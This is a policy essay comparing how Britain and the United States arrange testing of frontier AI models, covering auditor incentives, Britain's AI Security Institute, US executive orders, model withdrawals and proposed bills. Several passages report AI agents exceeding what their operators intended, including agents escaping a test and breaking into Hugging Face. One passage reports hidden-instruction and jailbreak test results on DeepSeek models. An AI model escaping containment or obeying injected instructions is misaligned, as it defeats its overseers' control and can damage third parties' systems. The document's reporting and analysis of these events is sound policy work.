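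Governments can make private evaluators less financially dependent on the developers they assess. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators directly or set up a common pool of funding, so that no evaluator relies on a particular developer. Its proposal would also let evaluators publish criticism, provided they leave out confidential details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centres that the American government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres are outside the civil service, but using them would be closer to commissioning evaluations than to creating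 a market for them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best causal evidence on who should pay an auditor, drawn from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required many industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

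The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. The others continued as before. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, set in advance.
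- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

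Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and mostly at the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the problem was their incentives more than their character.

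The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, since plants got all of them together. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the source of the money. The result is also hard to apply to AI. Engineers can measure dust in a chimney twice and expect similar numbers, whereas the results of a model test depend partly on the tester's skill. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant after a bad report, but in Britain and much of the United States no authority could punish a developer solely because its model showed dangerous capabilities in a test.

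Still, the Gujarat result suggests a weakness in California's law, which forbids fees that depend on an auditor's findings but lets the company choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to skew their reports in their clients' favor even without such fees, because they wanted to be hired again.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Delegation can also fail when the supervisor is a large and respected agency. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing paid the employees who represented the FAA there, so they were less independent than a third-party AI evaluator would be.

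The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development but that the FAA never received a complete, current account of it. Information was scattered across documents, and officials who might have asked harder questions did not know there was a reason to. The panel also criticised the FAA for having too few specialists in the office that oversaw Boeing. About 45 people there supervised a programme involving some 1,500 Boeing employees.

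In findings published in September 2020, the transport committee of the House of Representatives blamed mistaken technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from the company.

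Not every inquiry blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue. Flying had become much safer over the decades the FAA relied on it, and the agency would have struggled to hire enough engineers to check everything itself. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which of the manufacturers' employees could act for it, and banned manufacturers from interfering with them.

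Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in evaluation, so the MAX is a case in which the state was still involved. The FAA could legally demand any document and refuse any certificate, but in this case it had too few people who understood the software and knew how it had changed.

### What a supervisor needs to know

Even a state that only supervises private evaluators needs technical skill. It has to judge whether applicants for a licence are competent, notice when a report leaves something out, and repeat enough tests that dishonest evaluators risk being caught. Repeating tests is the most demanding of these tasks because the people who do it need nearly the same skills as the evaluators.

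Suppose that five developers each release four frontier models a year, and that each model needs three in-depth tests for dangerous capabilities. At Stein and colleagues' figure of 10 to 100 people for a month per test, running all 60 tests would require the equivalent of 50 to 500 full-time staff. A state that repeated only a fifth of them would need 10 to 100. The inputs are guesses, and the supervisor would also need people to handle licences and read reports. Even the smaller team would need the same scarce specialists as a full testing body.

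California has given its agency a lighter task and no testing staff. The law requires the agency to consult AI companies, auditors and academics, and to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Outside advice can help a small agency write sensible criteria, but it is less useful for deciding whether an evaluator has missed something, because some of the advisers will work for the companies being evaluated.

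The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem at the federal level. It warns that the compulsory assessment proposed in one blueprint would have force only if the federal testing body had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier labs. The case for government-run assessment is weaker for the thousands of ordinary products that use AI, such as hiring software or medical chatbots, because no government could test them all alone.

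## Why does Britain test AI models itself?

Britain was the first country to set up a public body to test frontier models. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept it going, but none gave it a legal right to access models.

### Why ministers wanted their own testers

Rishi Sunak gave most of the reasons in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the institute opened. He said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, that they were competing to build the best models fastest, and that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, also saw a potential conflict of interest in letting private companies define the frontier of the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

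This argument calls for an independent tester, and a private evaluator such as METR could be one. Sunak's next argument, that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", applied only to the state. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, explains that testers try to map the routes by which a model's skills could lead to real harm, so that their tests match those routes. Doing this in detail often takes highly sensitive information about who might attack and how. A private firm could test a model's chemistry knowledge well without knowing which groups are seeking that expertise.

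Ministers also wanted their own evidence to act on. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that one purpose of the institute was "to ground government action and policy in independent evidence" (*Artificial intelligence update*, written statement HCWS314, 7 September 2026).

Narayan (2026) returned to the theme on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, in which he recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. It then appointed inspectors, at first only four for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws.

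The comparison with factory inspectors is only partly accurate. The Factory Act of 1833 gave inspectors the right to enter any running mill. The AI institute has the expertise to test models, but it needs developers' permission to access them.

### Staff, money and methods

Narayan said in October that the institute has over a hundred technical experts. Stein and colleagues estimated that directly testing a $25 billion American AI industry would take 100 to 2,000 staff. The institute is near the bottom of that range, and the American industry is now several times larger. Britain can operate with fewer staff partly because the institute concentrates on the most capable models and the most severe risks.

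To recruit these people, the institute pays well above ordinary civil-service rates, though AI companies can still pay much more. The institute's 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, more than half the pay was a "technical talent allowance" added to a standard salary.

The government started with £100 million in 2023. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards. Ministers also cite £500 million from the same Budget, but that sum also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government promised the institute priority access to Britain's public supercomputers.

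The October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so two companies whose products Britain tests could contribute more to it than the British state does. The credits don't go to the institute, but they may make ministers more reluctant to quarrel with either company.

In its first year, the institute planned its tests in three tiers:

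1. Automated tests cover many subjects quickly. They take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, but they are too inaccurate to support strong conclusions alone.
2. If a result is worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two drawing out the model's skills by hand and devising new attacks on its safeguards.
3. A large jump in capability, or a worrying result in the second tier, leads to several weeks of probing by specialists. This may include an uplift study, with internet search or other existing tools as the comparison.

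By those estimates, the institute's few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not enough to finish and write up even the first tier, though its tools have presumably become faster since.

The institute writes its tests in Inspect, software that it built itself. Inspect handles the routine parts of an evaluation, such as holding a long conversation with a model, giving it tools and grading its answers. Companies, academics and other governments can use Inspect for free, so outsiders can check the software behind the British tests even where the questions are secret.

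The institute also publishes research papers, a report on trends and the results of many individual tests. In 2024 it released results for several models without naming them, but it now usually names the model and explains the test's limits.

In its first year, the institute considered the science too young for a good result to serve as a certificate of safety.

### What the tests found in 2026

In May 2026 the institute published an estimate of how fast models' cyber skills were growing. Since late 2024, the tasks that the leading models could reliably finish had become twice as long every five months. Ministers have used this result more than any other. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. At the reported rate, that length grows about fivefold in a year and twelvefold in eighteen months, for example from 15 minutes to three hours.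 Narayan told Parliament that the most recent models substantially exceeded this trend.

Such a trend depends on which tasks are chosen and what counts as "reliably". But it gives a government a rough idea of how much time it has to prepare, which a single test cannot. If the trend held, models would be able to complete tasks almost 28 times as long by the time a government finished defences that take two years to build.

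The institute's tests on simulated networks fit the trend. In April, Mythos Preview completed a whole attack only some of the time, and later in the year two OpenAI models reliably completed the much harder Zero Energy range.

Developers fix some of the problems the institute finds before the public hears of them. In one model, testers found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.

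Narayan's September statement lists the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that reported incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. All the incidents happened in testing or development environments, and the institute had deliberately given its agents access to the internet. The institute stopped the affected work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time and isolating agents more strictly.

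Narayan added that following existing good practice, including advice from Britain's own National Cyber Security Centre, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. A government that runs dangerous tests takes on some of the risks it wants companies to control and has to meet the same standards.

### Testing by permission

The institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to models before release. This arrangement was already failing in 2024. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a Commons science committee report that found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access, because refusal broke the agreement made at Bletchley Park.

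It failed more publicly in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies might hold back new models, as the White House had reportedly asked them to do.

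The interruption was short. On 3 December, the Foreign Office stated in *USA*, a parliamentary question and answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment".

The institute can test a public model without the developer's permission, as any customer can. But it may have to get around the model's safeguards instead of testing without them, and it finds problems when other customers can already exploit them.

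### The bill that never arrived

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. According to *The Guardian*, the bill would have required companies to hand over their models to the institute for testing.

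Ministers delayed plans to regulate AI. *The Guardian* reported that they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to mark a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Its research remained broader than the new name suggests. A study published that December found that training could make models up to 51% more persuasive on political questions, but also less accurate.

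Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. The institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Narayan, who oversees it, gained a seat at the cabinet table.

This was almost the opposite of Kyle's plan, because the institute moved closer to ministers instead of to arm's length, and it still had no right to test models. Being closer probably helps its warnings reach the prime minister, but it could also make it harder for the institute to publish something that embarrasses him, since no statute protects its independence.

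### The dispute over a regulator

After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, MPs began to ask whether voluntary commitments were enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, put that question to Narayan in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October, another committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four AI companies, and finally the institute and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

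The same committee published its conclusions on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the state disagree about a model's safety. In the last case, the company currently decides. The committee wants a statutory regulator, separate from the institute. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, of which four bear directly on evaluation:

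- The state has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims as a matter of course.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- The state has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another group of parliamentarians, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already recommended a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, but mainly to deal with harms such as sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. Judging those uses takes different skills from testing whether a model can attack a power station. "An AI regulator" could therefore mean two quite different bodies, or one body that does both jobs.

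Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would not rely on law alone.

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), then sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November. The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far this would go was highly uncertain. They also believed, again with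 high uncertainty, that without a change of course AI might improve more quickly than people learn to supervise and control it.

The directors did not ask for new powers in either passage. Burnham responded with four principles. One was that independent experts should check whether developers manage their risks, possibly from inside the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It also asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, an offer they can decline.

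The letter also points to a limit of testing finished models, which cannot establish how much AI speeds up a company's research. An outsider needs the company's internal data for that. Anthropic gave METR such data, and METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But the published report had redactions, and MPs asked for the full text. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked to see the report in confidence and set a deadline of 11 December.

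### Would legal powers cost the institute its access?

Companies can be frank with the institute because its findings carry few penalties. A developer can fix a hole that testers find in a model's safeguards and then launch. If the same finding could reach a regulator with the power to halt the launch, the company's lawyers would probably want to review what its engineers tell the testers. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it is much harder to make engineers suggest where to look or quickly fix a broken connection when testing time is short.

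Yet cooperation failed in 2024 and again in September 2026, even though the institute had no powers for companies to fear. Legal powers might not have secured access in September either, because the pressure reportedly came from Washington. A British statute could have given Anthropic grounds to refuse the White House, or it could have left the company facing conflicting demands from two governments, in which case it would probably have obeyed the American one.

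Some developers now ask for rules. Burnham told MPs that people in the industry had said intervention was needed, and White notes in the letter that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for AI safety legislation. But a company that supports legislation in general might not accept a British official's decision to stop a particular release.

The effect on cooperation probably depends on which power Parliament grants. A right of access would change little for developers that already share their models, and it would stop others from gaining an advantage by refusing. A power to halt a release would give companies a much stronger reason to be guarded, which supports keeping the regulator separate from the institute, as the committee wants.

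But the separation would be hard to maintain, because the regulator would need evidence about frontier models and the institute would be the obvious source. If the institute passed on everything it found, companies would soon treat its scientists as the regulator's investigators. But without any of those findings, the regulator would have to build a second testing team from the same small pool of experts. Parliament could set a rule in between, such as giving developers a short time to fix a flaw before the institute must report it, unless the danger is immediate.

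No version of the law would reach every model. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading ones. Britain could threaten to keep a product off its market, but that would matter less to a company with few British customers. The threat would also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The institute can test such a model without permission as soon as it is released, but by then no regulator can recall it.

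## Why has the United States changed its answer?

The United States announced a testing body the same month Britain opened its own, but has since changed the body's purpose and moved some of the work elsewhere. In 2023 the federal government wanted scientists at its standards agency to test models for safety. From 2025 it wanted them to look for security risks and support American industry. In 2026 it put an intelligence agency in charge of classified tests, forced two models off the market, and then asked the companies to police themselves. Congress has passed no law deciding who should test frontier models, so presidents and their appointees could make these changes on their own.

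### From safety to security

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and cannot regulate AI companies, so the institute, like Britain's, could test models only if their developers agreed. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

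Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and said the centre would help American companies innovate.

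The centre's tests changed less than its name. It kept its voluntary agreements, and its new instructions still covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and to resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from safety (such as whether a model's behaviour fits human values) to security (such as protection against cyberattacks). Testing whether a model can write malware serves both purposes, but testing whether it deceives its own users is harder to justify under a national security mandate.

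### Tests of Chinese models

The centre did its best-known work under its new name in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks. It didn't need anyone's permission, because DeepSeek lets people download its models.

The largest gaps were in security. When the testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. The DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.

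These results help an agency or company choose between the models. They are weaker evidence that American models are safe, because a model can be much harder to misuse than DeepSeek's and still be dangerous. A determined attacker would also try more than one jailbreak. Lutnick used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and his department has an interest in that conclusion because it promotes American exports. The measurements may well be sound, but other governments have good reason to want someone else to repeat them.

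### How Executive Order 14409 works

The next change followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the president's June executive order to that announcement.

The administration was divided over how far to go. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, Trump rejected a draft in May that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that an opponent was surprised by the outcome and called it a win for officials concerned with safety over the faction around Trump's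 adviser David Sacks, which wants AI to develop as fast as possible.

The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
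2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

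The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If general release came a month later, the government would have had the model for two months by then.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. The review could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or the time is too short.

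The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so they would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon unless the model was also good at hacking. A score for hacking skill also would not show whether a model might attack someone without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

This order barely involves the US centre and does not name it. The three lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, and BGR reports that the May draft lacked even this requirement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes putting an intelligence agency in the lead role for evaluating commercial AI as a significant choice.

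The NSA's classified knowledge of how states attack networks is a good reason to involve it. But the NSA helps set the threshold, and its director decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside experts are in a position to catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for trusted partners, so a firm that the government turns down cannot tell whether it qualified. The federation wants outside assessors at federally funded research centres and wants NIST to publish the criteria for partners.

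Many agencies, including the aviation regulator, both write a standard and apply it. But aircraft manufacturers can read the standard, dispute a finding and go to court, and secret benchmarks make all of that harder. Secrecy does keep developers from training models on the questions, so the federation's cleared outside assessors seem like a sensible compromise, since they could check the work without exposing the tests.

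The security agencies also want to use the models they assess. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Their interest in using a powerful hacking tool may affect how they judge its risks.

### The withdrawal of two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days.

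The Commerce Department did this with a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to the models anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both models off for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

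The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the concern was reported methods of jailbreaking the models. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* reports that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies that company, with some caution, as Amazon, and calls the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold to base it on. The classified benchmarks from the executive order were not due until 1 August, seven weeks after the decision.

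Export law was probably the quickest tool available, but it fits poorly. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay from the Harvard Law Review questions whether access to a chatbot counts, because the chatbot's answers do not exist until it generates them. The Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled goods, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

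The department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks after imposing them. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, among other conditions.

Other developers could see what had happened. On 26 June OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. A week later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now choosing who got the newest models early (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that it did not approve private companies' releases.

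### A framework kept secret

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, a White House official confirmed to reporters at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the administration has not published it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the group behind it as led by the NSA. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers temporarily lost access in September after a reported White House request.

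Adam Conner, who also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, argues that the June withdrawal, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework amount to a licensing system that no law authorizes. According to a second essay on Just Security, courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a statute. But a court can rule only if someone sues. A developer that has "voluntarily" delayed a launch has little to sue over, and it needs the government's goodwill for its next model.

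Conner says an administration could abuse the arrangement, for example by granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one, or by holding back a model while letting a rival company release a similar one. There is no evidence that either has happened. Still, the administration was already in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not easily tell whether it acted in June out of concern about hacking or hostility to the company. Conner accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate. The government had no test result to publish, though one would have helped to settle the question.

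The free-market James Madison Institute shares Conner's fear, warning that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The institute argues that no new law is needed, because developers could show models with new capabilities to the US centre a few weeks before release. The events of June count against the institute's view, because the choke point appeared without any new law and lacked safeguards because no law had created them.

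### What remains of the US centre

While the security agencies took on this work, the centre lost influence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Stein and colleagues estimate that an in-depth test of whether an AI system can help with biological weapons occupies 10 to 100 people for a month. All 33 people working together could therefore complete three of the smallest tests in a month or one of the largest in three months.

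The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In September Trump signed an order that adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer, now says the agency is updating its communications to match. The order is presumably why the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October.

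Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Britain has also moved its institute closer to the head of government, but that institute still publishes results under its own name. Because the American centre no longer does, outsiders could not tell if someone changed its findings.

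### Self-policing and its critics

In September, after several AI agents had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. By early December his Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

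Self-policing is hard to reconcile with the withdrawal of a company's products. The administration may be dividing the work by type of risk, with security agencies testing in secret for hacking risks and companies and the auditors they hire handling everything else. But the administration has not explained its policy this way, and the June withdrawal looks more like improvisation than the start of a plan.

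Those who favour letting AI companies police themselves mostly worry about slowing development. Trump's June order attributes American leadership in AI to talent and to the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". A company can also test a model throughout its development, whereas an outside evaluator usually sees it near the end.

The summer's incidents weakened this case, because they happened at companies that were already policing themselves. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to demand that government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. The letter also asks for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). Its signatories range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, which is better known for its work on marriage.

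Others want the government to test only for threats to national security, where its classified knowledge gives it an advantage. This limit would also give officials less scope to interfere with ordinary products. But security threats are hard to separate from safety failures. An agent that accidentally escapes from a company's servers is a safety failure, and it becomes a security problem once it reaches someone else's network.

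Supporters of an independent technical agency want expert testers whom politicians cannot easily overrule. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" should carry out policy in this field. The centre was close to this model in 2024, but it depended on the president's support and lost its independence without a vote in Congress.

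Some developers also want a stronger centre. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, and it also makes commercial sense, because a company that could lose a product overnight over a rival's complaint would benefit from a competent tester with known methods. Developers that support testing do not always support a power to stop releases. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and argued that it might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

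### What three bills would have the state test

Congress has been slower than the White House, and its proposals have changed quickly. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have established the centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Its July successor, the FRONTIER Act, did not mention the centre. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text gave the work to a new under secretary, whom the commerce secretary could appoint without a Senate vote.

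The July bill also uses a different threshold from the executive order. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in any later training. A developer can calculate the total before anyone tests the model. The order's threshold depends on the model's hacking skill, so someone has to run the secret benchmarks first. Counting operations is simpler and more open, but a more efficient model could be dangerous and still fall below the bill's threshold.

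By early December there were three main proposals. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, which its three sponsors released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

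| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must meet | Safety standards set by the government | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Support | Two Democrats and one Republican | A Democratic sponsor | A Democratic sponsor |

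Only the SAFE AI Act would have the state do the testing itself. It would also extend testing to models that a company uses only internally. Otherwise, a developer could use a powerful model in its own research for months before any outsider examined it. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Enforcing such a limit would require continuous access to a company's internal data, which is probably one reason for placing evaluators inside the company.

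The bill's sponsors reject self-policing. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, emphasised clear rules and an outside check on companies' work.

The objection to the NSA's double role also applies to this bill, because the government would set the standards, run the tests and decide whether to block a release. But the standards would be based on a statute, and the sponsors promise due process, which the secret framework does not offer. The bill would end the separation between testing and regulation that has let companies be fairly frank with government scientists.

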